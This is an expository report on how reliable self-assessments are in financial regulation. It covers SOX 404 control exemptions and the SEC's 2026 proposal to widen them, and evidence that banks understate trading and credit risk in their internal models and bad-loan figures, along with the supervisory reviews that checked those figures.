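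*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examines the accounts themselves, at companies worth less than $150 million. After the exempt companies began to assess their own controls, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell by significantly more than that of slightly larger companies that had outside audits of their controls. Accounting entries that depend heavily on managers' judgement, which are a common way of flattering results, also fell by significantly more. This fits the idea that having to look for weaknesses improves the accounts. But the comparison somewhat favours the exempt companies, because the audited companies had been through the same exercise years earlier and may have had less room to improve.

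The 2020 change allowed researchers to study the reverse case, companies that had been required to have control audits and could now stop. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited, 2024) compared changes at these companies with changes over the same period at companies that still needed a control audit. Most of the newly exempt companies dropped the audit, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how often management disclosed material weaknesses or in the quality of the accounts.

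This is encouraging, but these companies had built their controls while an auditor was testing them, and neglect could take years to show. They also had little revenue, so they did little of the accounting that most often goes wrong. The SEC notes that such companies restate their financial statements less often than others.

These studies suggest that at small companies with audited accounts, much of the improvement came from requiring managers to assess their controls and sign the result. The control audit seems to have brought some further improvement, as the fall from 9.3% to 5.8% reported by Ge and her colleagues implies, but at a much higher cost per company.

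### Restatements at exempt and audited companies

If the exemption made accounts less reliable, exempt companies should restate them more often. GAO found in 2013 that a larger percentage of exempt companies than non-exempt companies restated in most years from 2005 to 2011. But the difference may not have been large, because exempt companies made up 62% of the companies that restated during those years (2,834 of 4,536) and about 61% of all public companies in 2010.

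Later figures also depend on which companies one compares. The rates below are yearly averages for restatements that corrected material errors. The earlier rates come from an SEC analysis that GAO reproduced in 2025, and the later rates come from the SEC's 2026 proposal.

| Type of company | 2014–2016 | 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest, with attestation | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Mid-sized, with attestation | 2.7% | 4.8% |
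| Small or low-revenue, exempt | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Newly listed, exempt | 4.0% | 14.7% |

The small, exempt companies restated their accounts far more often than the largest companies but about as often as the mid-sized ones, which resemble them more. Much of the high recent rate for newly listed companies comes from 2021, when many shell companies created to buy other businesses had to correct the same technical error. Newly listed companies are also young, so their record can't be attributed to the exemption alone. Companies under less scrutiny may also have more undetected errors.

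GAO's 2025 report examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 non-exempt companies (59%). This sample does not generalise to other companies. If the two groups really had the same rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The figures don't measure how often companies warned investors before restating, because a company that admits weak controls along with a restatement may have called them effective the year before.

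### The proposal to exempt most listed companies

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to extend the exemption to all but the largest companies. A company would need an outside audit of its controls only if it had a public float of at least $2 billion and had been filing public reports for at least five years. The float threshold is now $75 million for most companies. About 81% of listed companies would be exempt under the proposal. According to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026), they account for only 6.5% of total public float.

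More than half of listed companies are already exempt from an outside audit of their controls. The SEC's proposal would exempt another 1,596, about 60% of the companies that now need one. These companies would still have to maintain controls, publish management's assessment of them and have their accounts audited, according to White & Case's *The SEC's filer status proposal*.

The SEC estimates that the whole package, which also relaxes other disclosure rules, would save companies $1.9 billion a year. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that lighter rules would make it more attractive to be a public company. The number of companies filing domestic reports fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, but the SEC cites a study that found regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline.

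On the risk to investors, the SEC points out that the newly exempt companies would be larger and more established than those exempt now. Analysts and big investors watch them more closely, and auditors have recently tested their controls, so any decline should be gradual. Companies could also keep the audit voluntarily, although fewer than 6% of exempt companies did so in 2024.

The SEC concedes that larger companies may have stronger controls partly because auditors have been testing them. If so, their good record is weak evidence that they don't need the audits. The most reassuring studies also concern very small companies or those with little revenue. A manufacturer with a float of $1.5 billion and subsidiaries in ten countries has many more places where a weakness could go unnoticed than a biotechnology firm with no sales.

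Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, opposed the proposal in a letter to the SEC. He pointed out that the five-year condition would exempt some very large companies, such as GE Vernova, which has 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion. GE Vernova would qualify because it split from General Electric only recently, although it already has an auditor's opinion on its controls. Georgiev also rejected the 6.5% share of total float as a measure of the proposal's reach, because disclosure rules are meant to inform investors about each company, not the market as a whole.

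Georgiev also questions whether the SEC has the authority to go this far. When Congress created the permanent exemption in 2010, it defined the exempt companies using the SEC's own size categories, so the SEC can widen the exemption by redefining a category. But Georgiev doubts that Congress meant to let the SEC excuse most public companies from a requirement that Congress had imposed.

Comments were due by 20 July 2026, and the SEC has not yet adopted the rule. LexBlog reports that the SEC could adopt it as early as the first half of 2027.

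## Banks' ratings of their own risk management

A listed company's control report covers only its accounts. Banks also face operational risks, such as fraud, computer failures and payments to the wrong person. They use statistical models to estimate trading and credit losses, but most find out which everyday procedures are failing partly by asking the people who run them.

In a risk and control self-assessment, a business unit lists what could go wrong and rates each risk as if there were no controls (the inherent risk). It then rates the controls and reports the risk that remains (the residual risk).

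Suppose fraudsters pose as a bank's suppliers and send its payments team new bank details. Without controls, the team would expect ten such frauds a year at $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. The bank rates expected losses above $500,000 a year as high risk and those below $150,000 as low risk. As a control, the team phones the supplier before changing the details, and it estimates that these calls stop 95% of the frauds. That leaves an expected loss of $100,000 a year, so the team reports a low risk. But if clerks skip the call on busy days and the control stops only 70% of the frauds, the expected loss is $600,000 a year, which is high risk.

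The team in this example judged the danger of the fraud correctly and went wrong only on the control. If $L$ is the expected loss without controls and $e$ is the share that the controls prevent, the remaining risk is

$$L(1-e).$$

A small change in $e$ can therefore have a large effect. Lowering the estimate from 95% to 90% doubles the remaining loss. A team that uses words instead of percentages can similarly understate the remaining loss by calling a control "strong" when it is only adequate.

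The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international standards, asked 60 large banks in 20 countries how they assess their own risks and controls. Its *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014) found that most of the banks had some form of self-assessment, but fewer than half used it across the whole bank. Some did not record the inherent risk, the quality of the controls and the residual risk separately, or left at least one of them out. If a bank records only the residual risk, a reviewer cannot tell whether a low rating reflects a minor danger or a generous view of the controls.

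### Checking the ratings against losses and audits

A bank could test its units' ratings against later losses. Most banks in the 2014 review had an established process for collecting data on operational losses, but the Basel Committee mentions only one that used the data to look for risks or controls that units had misrated. Some banks compared managers' ratings with internal auditors' findings. At a few others, the team responsible for operational risk did not have direct access to those findings. The review gives no figures on how often these comparisons exposed a wrong rating, so it offers little direct evidence of the assessments' accuracy.

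Losses are also a weak test of controls against rare events. Suppose a unit believes its controls leave a 2% chance of a serious loss each year, when the true chance is 10%. There is still a 59% chance that five years will pass without such a loss, in which case the unit's rating will seem accurate. Near-misses would provide more evidence, but only a few banks collected data on all their operational events, including those that caused no loss. Many banks also struggled to keep complete loss records, and commonly relied on managers to attest that they had reported every event they knew of. A unit that overlooks its own failures could therefore have both a good rating and a clean loss record.

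Supervisors expect a bank's central risk team to challenge a business unit's ratings, and its internal auditors to review the whole arrangement. Bankers call the unit, the risk team and the auditors the "three lines of defence".

Most of the 60 banks told the Basel Committee that they fully complied with this principle, but their written comments described weaknesses. Some had trouble applying the central team's challenge consistently or showing evidence of it. Many had not fully developed a programme to check the quality of that challenge. A few had given the central team tasks that belonged to the business units, so it could end up checking its own work.

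The top mark was supposed to mean that a bank had evidence of compliance and no outstanding problems. The review doesn't show which comments belong to which bank's marks, so some of these problems may come from banks that gave themselves a lower mark. But the Committee evidently thought the marks made the arrangements look more uniform than they were, and concluded that banks had made too little progress overall. It had not sent anyone to the banks to check their answers.

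The Committee also noticed that although most banks rated traditional controls, such as approval limits, as well established, only half said they had fully implemented a formal process for verifying management's controls. Many banks therefore had limited means of knowing whether their controls worked.

### The test of banks' risk data

The best test of banks' self-ratings comes from the Committee's principles on risk data, known as BCBS 239. The financial crisis that began in 2007 had exposed computer systems too poor for managing a large bank's risks. A bank should be able to add up quickly, for example, what all its subsidiaries would lose if one big borrower collapsed. The Committee published the principles in January 2013. Eleven apply to banks and cover matters such as governance, computer systems, data accuracy and the distribution of reports to managers. The banks that the authorities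 considered most important to the global financial system had until January 2016 to comply.

Banks rated themselves for the Basel Committee's first three progress reports, starting with *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2013). The scale ran from 1 (not implemented) to 4 (fully compliant). The third report, published in December 2015, recommended an independent evaluation early in 2016, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Supervisors did the rating from the March 2017 report onwards.

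The table shows how many banks had the top mark on all eleven principles in each report except that of December 2015.

| Report | Who rated the banks | Banks compared | Fully compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | The banks | 30 | 0 |
| January 2015 | The banks | 30 | 0 |
| March 2017 | Supervisors | 30 | 1 |
| June 2018 | Supervisors | 30 | 3 |
| April 2020 | Supervisors | 34 | 0 |
| November 2023 | Supervisors | 31 | 2 |

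Full compliance is a demanding measure, because a bank that needs only minor work on one principle fails it. A bank with an 80% chance of the top mark on each of the eleven principles would have only a 9% chance of earning all eleven if the marks were independent. In practice the marks are related, since good computer systems help with most of the principles. Even so, the low counts don't mean that the banks had done almost nothing, as most were at least largely compliant across the principles in the Basel Committee's report of November 2023.

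### Overrating and misjudgement

In the Basel Committee's report of January 2015, 17 of the 30 banks rated themselves materially non-compliant on computer systems, and none claimed full compliance. The banks admitted weaknesses, unlike the US companies that called their controls effective and later had to correct their accounts, but they had less to lose by doing so. They rated themselves before the deadline, and the Committee published only combined results, so investors could not see which banks had admitted what. National supervisors also went through the answers with each bank and could question ratings they doubted.

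Some of the more detailed ratings show signs of being too high. Nine banks gave themselves the top mark for producing risk reports that covered everything important, but seven of them conceded that the data they could gather for such reports were not fully complete. The Basel Committee suggested that banks might be overstating their compliance on reporting, since a prompt report is of limited use if its figures are unreliable. Supervisors still found the ratings "generally credible", although the Committee had not asked them to validate the ratings.

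Two other accounts also describe some overrating, though neither quantifies it. Culp, in *Risk aggregation and reporting challenges intensify for banks*, took the 2013 report to suggest that some banks had been "a bit too rosy". Deloitte, which advises banks on this work, wrote in Mondaq's *BCBS 239* (2018) that banks had sometimes given supervisors optimistic views of their compliance.

Banks also played down the gaps they admitted. Nine or ten expected to miss the deadline for computer systems, but none thought this would materially harm its decisions about risk. They planned to have staff assemble figures by hand in the meantime. Yet banks often commented that their systems were adequate in normal times but not in a crisis, when managers most need the figures. Company managers in Bedard and Graham's study had likewise tended to grade flaws as less severe than auditors did.

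The banks' forecasts were much less accurate than their ratings. In 2013, 20 of the 30 banks expected to comply by January 2016. A year later, 16 expected to meet that deadline, but only one bank did, so at least 15 of those 16 forecasts were wrong.

Much of this looks like honest misjudgement. Sixteen banks lowered their own rating on at least one principle between the first two surveys, which a bank trying to inflate its ratings would have little reason to do. Some said they now better understood how much the principles covered, and others reported delays to large computer projects. But banks did not always apply this lesson to their forecasts. Of the 15 that rated themselves materially non-compliant on the accuracy of their data, 10 still expected to comply with that principle on time.

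The forecasts did not improve once supervisors were completing the surveys. According to Investment Executive, the March 2017 report forecast that one more bank would comply shortly and another 24 by the end of 2018. No bank was fully compliant by then, according to the Basel Committee's April 2020 report. That report gave 2020 or earlier as the expected compliance date for 23 banks, but by June 2022 supervisors judged only two to be fully compliant. Supervisors had less reason than the banks to be optimistic, so the errors in these forecasts suggest that the work was hard to predict. However, supervisors may simply have passed on dates from the banks' own plans.

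The Basel Committee (2018) blamed the slow progress mainly on complex computer projects that depended on one another. If a bank has to merge ten systems before it can produce one reliable total, a delay to any of them can hold up that total. But the 2023 report also describes programmes that were often underfunded and got too little attention from boards and senior managers. A bank can honestly underestimate a project and also give it too low a priority.

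A survey from early 2015 suggests that some banks may have been more optimistic with their supervisors than they were in private. According to *Big banks expect to miss Basel risk data deadline*, the data and analytics firm Markit found that only 17% of 29 banks expected to meet the deadline. In the Committee's survey, 16 of 30 banks (53%) expected to meet it. The gap is too large to attribute to chance if the two groups of banks were similar, but Markit may have surveyed different banks or asked a different question.

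### How far supervisors' ratings can serve as a benchmark

Supervisors' ratings also changed for reasons that had little to do with how well banks were performing. In its June 2018 report, the Basel Committee counted three fully compliant banks. In its next report it counted none, even though the average mark had risen on every principle. The Committee attributes the downgrades partly to deeper analysis and to banks widening the scope of their projects. Between 2019 and 2022 the average mark fell on some principles, and the Committee thinks more intrusive supervision, such as on-site inspections, may be part of the reason. It also says the pandemic and other shocks exposed further weaknesses. If supervisors found more problems because they looked harder, some of their earlier marks were too generous too.

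According to Shearman & Sterling, the European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed 25 eurozone banks and found that most of the problems came from unclear responsibility for data quality. The review included a "fire drill", in which banks had to explain in detail how they produced two figures, one on bad loans to small businesses and one on withdrawals by depositors. Deloitte considered this more intrusive than the Committee's survey, with results that were easier to compare because every bank faced the same exercise.

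*Regulators bristle at slow progress on BCBS 239* reports that the ECB concluded none of the banks it supervised was fully compliant. It also quotes a Swiss bank executive who believes the three banks with full marks in 2018 were American. If so, American banks may have been ahead, or their supervisors may have been easier to satisfy.

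## Banks' own estimates of trading and credit risk

Banks faced few consequences for honestly giving their own risk data a low rating, but an honest estimate of their possible losses on trades and loans can be expensive because it helps determine how much capital they need. Capital is the shareholders' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks usually find it cheaper to fund themselves by borrowing, so a bank that reports less risk saves money immediately, even if its estimate is wrong.

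These estimates are also easier to check than most self-assessments. Trading losses appear within a day, and several banks often lend to the same company, so researchers can compare the banks' estimates of its credit risk.

### How a low estimate can pay

Banks usually estimate trading risk using value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. A one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. To estimate VaR, a bank can calculate how each of the past 500 trading days' price changes would affect its current holdings, then find the loss that only the five worst days exceed.

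A day on which the bank loses more than its reported VaR is called an exception. With about 250 trading days in a year, a bank with an accurate model should have two or three. The Basel Committee's 1996 rules use this count to discipline banks that report too little risk. In its basic form, the capital charge for trading is

$$\text{charge} = k \times \text{VaR}.$$

The rule uses a ten-day VaR, normally averaged over the past 60 trading days, and the multiplier $k$ rises with the number of exceptions in the past year. If a bank's true VaR is 100, an honest report would lead to a charge of 300. The last column shows the charge if the bank reports 80 instead.

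| Exceptions in the past year | $k$ | Charge if the bank reports 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 240 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 272 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 280 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 292 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 300 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 308 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 320 |

The penalty cancels the saving only when the bank has eight exceptions. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, a bank that reports 80 should expect about eight exceptions a year, so the scale looks about right for an understatement of this size. But by chance, the bank would have seven or fewer in a little under half of all years, and would then still need less capital than an honest bank.

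The scale does little to deter larger understatements because $k$ stops at 4. A bank that reports 50 faces a capital charge of at most 200, however many exceptions it has. The supervisor's reaction should deter such a bank instead. Supervisors call zero to four exceptions the green zone, five to nine the yellow zone, and ten or more the red zone. A bank in the yellow zone has to show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model and impose a harsher standard formula.

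The penalty also comes later than the saving, because exceptions take time to accumulate. To deter false reports, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from them, but a bank that is short of capital now may care much more about this quarter's charge than next year's. By next year it may have earned profits or be able to sell new shares at a better price.

### Exceptions at banks short of capital

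Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks report too little risk when their capital is low. They collected VaR figures and exceptions from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A riskier bank should report a higher VaR but shouldn't have more exceptions, so if exceptions become more frequent when a bank is short of capital, its estimates have become too low.

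Banks overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis, when regulators most needed accurate estimates. An accurate model would produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks had 0.09 a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. The average over the whole period was 0.54, close enough to 0.63 that the estimates looked accurate.

Honest banks also have exceptions in a crisis, because prices move more than past data suggest. Begley and his co-authors therefore compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' funds relative to its assets) was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, this corresponds to reporting a VaR about 20% too low, as the bank in the example did. The average charge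 for trading risk at these banks was about $1.7 billion in 2008, so 20% of it would be more than $300 million.

This could have happened without deliberate underreporting, because a bank that the crisis caught unprepared might have had both a poor model and large losses that reduced its equity. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used the jump in the penalty scale at five exceptions. A bank with four exceptions in the past three quarters will probably enter the yellow zone even if it reports honestly, so it has less to lose from further exceptions than a bank with three. Model quality, however, is unlikely to change abruptly between three exceptions and four.

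Banks with two or three recent exceptions averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter, while those with four to seven averaged 2.48. This comparison alone isn't very convincing, because a bank with seven recent exceptions may well have a worse model than a bank with two. Stronger evidence is that low equity was more strongly associated with later exceptions above the threshold than below it, and that the researchers found no similar jump when they moved the threshold elsewhere. However, the group above the threshold contained only 24 quarterly observations.

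The evidence also comes mostly from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues left out the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and made the same comparisons within banks and quarters, they could no longer distinguish the effect of low equity from zero. Banks may understate their risk only when capital is very scarce, or the test could easily have missed a moderate bias because exceptions were so rare in the calm years. If a bank had been overstating its risk, lowering its estimate by 20% might not produce any exceptions.

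### Different estimates for the same borrower

A bank's main estimate for a loan is the probability that the borrower will default within the next year. The Basel II rules of 2004 let qualifying banks use their own estimates to calculate their capital requirements. Whether one borrower defaults in a single year is a poor test of the bank's estimate, since a company given a 1% chance of default will usually survive the year even if the true chance is 3%. Comparing different banks' estimates for the same company partly avoids this problem, because the company's true chance of default is the same whichever bank estimates it.

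Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly. They used confidential US data on 15 large banks from 2010 to 2013 and compared each bank's estimate for a loan with the median of the banks that reported one. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

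Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital was up to one percentage point, which is large given that the typical estimate is below 1%. The researchers calculated that cutting a borrower's estimated probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the loan's weight in the capital rules from 90% to 75%, so the bank needs about a sixth less capital for it.

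The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos followed the same bank over time, which suggests that it does not arise simply because more optimistic banks choose both to hold less capital and to give lower estimates. It was also stronger for privately held borrowers, about which there is less public information to contradict a bank. The estimates of banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks knew things about their borrowers that they left out of their estimates. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern.

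This method can show that banks disagree in a way that suits them, but it can't show which of them is right. If most banks in a syndicate are too cautious, the one with the lowest estimate may be the most accurate.

### German loans checked against defaults

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) also uses data on actual defaults. Germany introduced the Basel II rules in 2007, and 45 banks in the sample chose to use their own models. Supervisors had to approve the models one portfolio at a time, which took several years. In the meantime, a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not for others, although the bank reported estimates for both.

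Some companies borrowed from two banks, only one of which would need more capital if it gave a higher estimate of the company's default risk. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they counted towards capital. Overall, from 2008 to 2012, there was a similar gap in estimates, but actual defaults were higher where the estimates counted towards capital.

| | Estimate determines capital | Estimate has no effect on capital |
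|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital, 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans. Most of the difference came from the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in an estimate reduces required capital most when the estimate is already low, so a bank would gain most from being optimistic about these loans.

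Banks charged higher interest rates on loans with lower official risk estimates, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk and is hard to reconcile with honest error. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from other data and could do so for only a small part of the sample, but the difference remained when they compared loans to the same company in the same year.

The bias was larger in loans made after the reform, for which supervisors had no earlier figure for comparison, than in existing loans. Behn and his co-authors suggest that banks may have ignored unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers, but stress that they are not alleging outright fraud.

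They also consider a less deliberate explanation. Suppose three banks estimate a company's chance of default at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, and the truth is 1%. The most optimistic bank offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so it reports 0.5% to the supervisor. The banks' estimates are right on average, but the ones attached to actual loans are too low. This probably explains some of the gap, but not why banks charged higher interest on the loans they had officially judged safer.

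Supervisors had approved all of these models, but they examined each one separately and did not see the interest rates on individual loans. They would also have needed years of default data to show that a particular model was biased. The researchers could pool data from all 45 banks, which makes a systematic error much easier to see.

### Choosing a favourable method

A bank can produce a low risk estimate without breaking any rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova's *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* uses the public reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 to examine three choices that the rules on trading risk left open.

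Banks first choose how to generate possible losses. They can replay past price changes or use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random scenarios, including some that have never happened. Banks that used Monte Carlo simulation reported a VaR at least 10% higher. Banks can also either estimate a ten-day loss directly or multiply a one-day loss by the square root of ten, about 3.2. Multiplying raised reported risk by at least 13%. Finally, banks must use at least one year of past data, and those that used more reported about 50% more risk.

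The 50% figure is the least reliable of the three. Banks almost never changed how much data they used, so the figure comes from comparing different banks, which may also differ in what they trade. The banks that used more data also had more exceptions, so their higher estimates were not necessarily more accurate.

Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the choices associated with higher reported risk. Methods that gave lower figures were also unlikely to bring a penalty. Banks that did not use Monte Carlo simulation had more exceptions, but the sample average was 0.35 a quarter, or 1.4 a year, far below the five a year at which $k$ begins to rise. A bank could therefore choose one of these methods, describe it openly in its annual report and still pass the regulator's test in most years.

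This resembles the grading of control flaws at US companies, where managers could keep a flaw out of the public report by judging it slightly less severe. In both cases, an investigator may be unable to prove any single statement false. The bias shows only when someone compares many judgements and finds that they lean in the same direction.

### The case for internal models

Before Basel II, the rules put nearly all company loans in one category, so a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a sound company as for a loan to a shaky one. Because the shaky company paid more interest, this encouraged banks to take more risk within each category. A bank's own model can avoid this because it uses information that a regulator lacks, such as a borrower's payment record or the exact mix of trades on the bank's books.

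The German data give this argument some support. The models that supervisors had approved were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, but their estimates were too low overall. A model can rank borrowers well and still misjudge the level of risk. A regulator could correct a constant error by raising every estimate, but the German understatement was larger for some borrowers and some banks than for others, so a uniform correction would penalise the banks that had reported accurately.

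Behn and colleagues expect that having supervisors build the models would reduce the bias, but they doubt that it would solve the problem. Once banks know how a model works, they can look for borrowers whose risks it underestimates.

### Limits on models and floors under capital

Regulators have responded partly by restricting banks' use of internal models. In 2017 the Basel Committee replaced internal models of operational risk with a standard formula. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed that large US banks also stop using internal models for credit risk, though not for trading risk.

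The rules for trading have become more complicated than $k$ times VaR. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee added several charges, including one based on VaR in a period of market stress. *The VAR-centric models that never were*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that ordinary VaR now plays a surprisingly small role in most banks' model-based charges. The Committee has since replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, as the main measure. Banks can no longer ignore how large those losses might be, but the new measure is even more sensitive to the amount of past data it uses. Regulators still count VaR exceptions to test the models.

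The Committee's 2017 reforms also barred banks from using internal models to reduce their risk weights, which determine their capital requirements, below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. Suppose the standard formula would require 100 of capital and an accurate model would require 90. Before the reform, a bank whose model gave 50 could hold 40 less than the accurate model would require. With the floor, it must hold at least 72.5, which is 17.5 less.

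The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. If a bank needs 90 and its model gives 80, the floor has no effect and the bank still holds 10 too little. The floor also makes a safe bank that needs only 60 hold 72.5, and choosing safer borrowers won't lower that requirement unless the standard formula distinguishes them from riskier ones. This restores some of the incentive to take risks that internal models were meant to remove. But the regulator can apply a floor without knowing which banks are understating their risk.

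Another option is a better penalty. Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, found that the existing penalties gave banks only a weak incentive to improve their models. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter. If every bank has three exceptions after a market crash, the crash is probably the cause, but if one bank has nine while the others have one, supervisors should examine its estimates more closely. They also suggest taking account of how scarce capital was when the bank made its report, because a bank benefits most from a low estimate when capital is scarce. However, a heavier penalty could push an already weak bank closer to failure, so supervisors may be reluctant to impose one.

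Closer supervision may also help. Mariathasan and colleagues found that banks with low and high equity chose more similar methods where there were more supervisors per bank. They also cite a European Central Bank review of internal models, which concluded that banks' modelling choices had contributed to capital requirements that were too low. William Coen, a former secretary general of the Basel Committee, has called for external auditors to help assess the risk weights that banks calculate for their loans.

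## Banks' bad-loan figures and supervisors' recounts

Whether a loan has already gone bad is closer to a question of fact than its probability of default, which is a forecast that a bank can defend for years even if it is poor. Banks sort their loans into performing ones, which they expect borrowers to repay in full, and non-performing or "bad" ones. A supervisor can then use the same files to sort the same loans as of the same date. If both apply the same rules properly, the totals should match.

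Banks have a reason to put off calling a loan bad, because once they do, they must deduct the expected loss from profit as a provision. If a hotel owes €10 million and the bank expects to recover only €6 million, the provision is €4 million, which also reduces the bank's capital. The bank may be able to keep calling the loan performing by giving the hotel two more years to pay or lending it the money for the next instalment.

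### The European review of 2014

Before the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the eurozone's largest banks in November 2014, it worked with national supervisors to check the books of 130 banks as they stood on 31 December 2013. The ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) says that neither a bank's own auditor nor its day-to-day supervisor took part in that bank's review.

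The banks had €22 trillion of assets, too much to check loan by loan, so reviewers chose the portfolios most likely to contain errors, such as a bank's loans to shipping companies, until they had covered at least half of each bank's risk-weighted lending. Within a portfolio, they grouped borrowers by size and risk, read a sample of files from each group and applied the results to the rest of the group. For example, reviewers might check €40 million of a group's €200 million in loans that the bank calls performing. If €4 million of those are bad, they treat 10% of the remaining €160 million as bad too, which adds €16 million to the €4 million they found.

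Reviewers examined 119,120 borrowers and reclassified as non-performing 12.2% of those that the banks had classed as performing. National averages ranged from 6% for German banks to 32% for Slovenian ones. These figures probably overstate the error rate across all lending, because the ECB looked where it expected to find mistakes. It warns against applying the results to portfolios that it did not select.

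The review cut the stated value of the banks' assets by €48 billion. After tax, this lowered their combined capital by only about 3%, but some banks lost much more. At Monte dei Paschi di Siena in Italy, capital fell from 10.2% of risk-weighted assets to 7.0%, below the required 8%, according to the slides for the ECB's *Comprehensive Assessment Final results press conference* (2014).

The banks had often identified bad loans but understated how bad they were, and much of the €48 billion came from such loans. In the sampled files, reviewers added €8.1 billion of provisions for loans the banks had already admitted were bad and €6.6 billion for newly reclassified ones. Old valuations were part of the reason. Of about 170,000 pieces of collateral, mostly property and ships, some 105,000 had no recent independent valuation. Updating the values lowered the total by about 10%.

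### Loose definitions and wrong answers

Banks defined bad loans differently, so the ECB applied a common definition before reviewers read the files. It counted a borrower as non-performing if a significant payment was more than 90 days late, the loan had lost value under accounting rules, or the borrower was unlikely to pay.

| Stage of the review | Non-performing exposures (loans and similar commitments) |
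|---|---|
| Banks' own definitions | €743 billion |
| Common definition | €798 billion |
| After the file review and projection | €879 billion |

The recount raised the total of bad loans by €136 billion, or 18%. Applying a common definition accounts for €55 billion of this, which isn't evidence that any bank misapplied its own definition. About 28% of the banks had been using a looser definition than the ECB's, and 15% a stricter one. A bank with a loose definition could apply it perfectly and still report fewer bad loans than a competitor with identical borrowers and a stricter definition.

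Most of the other €81 billion also seems to reflect loose standards rather than mistakes by the banks. Accounting rules often allow several approaches, and the ECB told reviewers which one to use. For 44% of the reclassified borrowers, a warning sign was that the bank had eased the terms of a troubled loan, and for 37%, that the borrower's income did not cover its debt payments. Reviewers attributed only about 6% of these cases to a breach of accounting rules. If the loans involved were of average size, clear breaches would explain about €5 billion of the €136 billion. The true figure may be higher, since this estimate includes only breaches that reviewers specifically noted.

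Most of the gap therefore came from rules that let a bank give a favourable answer without giving a false one. A heavier penalty for false reports would have done little about that. A common definition added €55 billion to the bad-loan total even before the file review. The review made more difference for loans that take more judgement to classify. It raised bad home loans by 5%, bad loans to large companies by 16% and bad shipping loans by 27%. A bank can count a household's missed payments, but to judge a shipping company it may have to predict what the ships will earn.

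Reviewers could raise the provisions on a portfolio but not lower them, so if a bank had been too cautious about its home loans, this did not offset a shortfall on its shipping loans. But the banks had known since October 2013 that the check was coming. In the ECB's *Transcript of the comprehensive assessment press conference (with Q&A)* (2014), vice-president Vítor Constâncio says that banks had been increasing provisions "just preparing for the exercise", which left less for reviewers to find. The 18% is therefore the gap at banks that expected a recount, and it would probably have been larger at banks that did not.

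### India's review and the rule on publishing gaps

For seven years, until April 2015, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), let banks ease the terms of troubled loans and still class them as performing. It already doubted the banks' figures before it ended this policy. Business Standard's *Book excerpt* says that in late 2014 the RBI looked at every account worth 100 crore rupees (1 billion rupees) or more. Banks had stopped "restructuring" bad loans but were now "rectifying" them, and they had done this to most large accounts.

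The RBI completed a wider review in October 2015 and, according to Bandhopadhyay (2023), gave banks six quarters to correct their books. Inspectors compared how different banks had classified the same borrower. If one bank called a company's loan bad, the RBI required other banks that had lent to the company on similar terms to do the same. Plosser and Santos, by contrast, could show only that American banks disagreed about a company, not which bank was right.

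In April 2017 the RBI's *Disclosure in the "Notes to Accounts" to the Financial Statements* (2017) introduced a requirement for some banks to publish their own figures beside the RBI's. A bank had to do this if the bad loans it had missed exceeded 15% of the new bad loans it had reported that year, or if the missing provisions exceeded 15% of its net profit.

The first test is strictest for banks that report few new bad loans. A bank that reports 1,000 crore of new bad loans can miss 150 crore more without having to publish the gap under this test, while a bank that reports only 100 crore must publish any gap above 15 crore.

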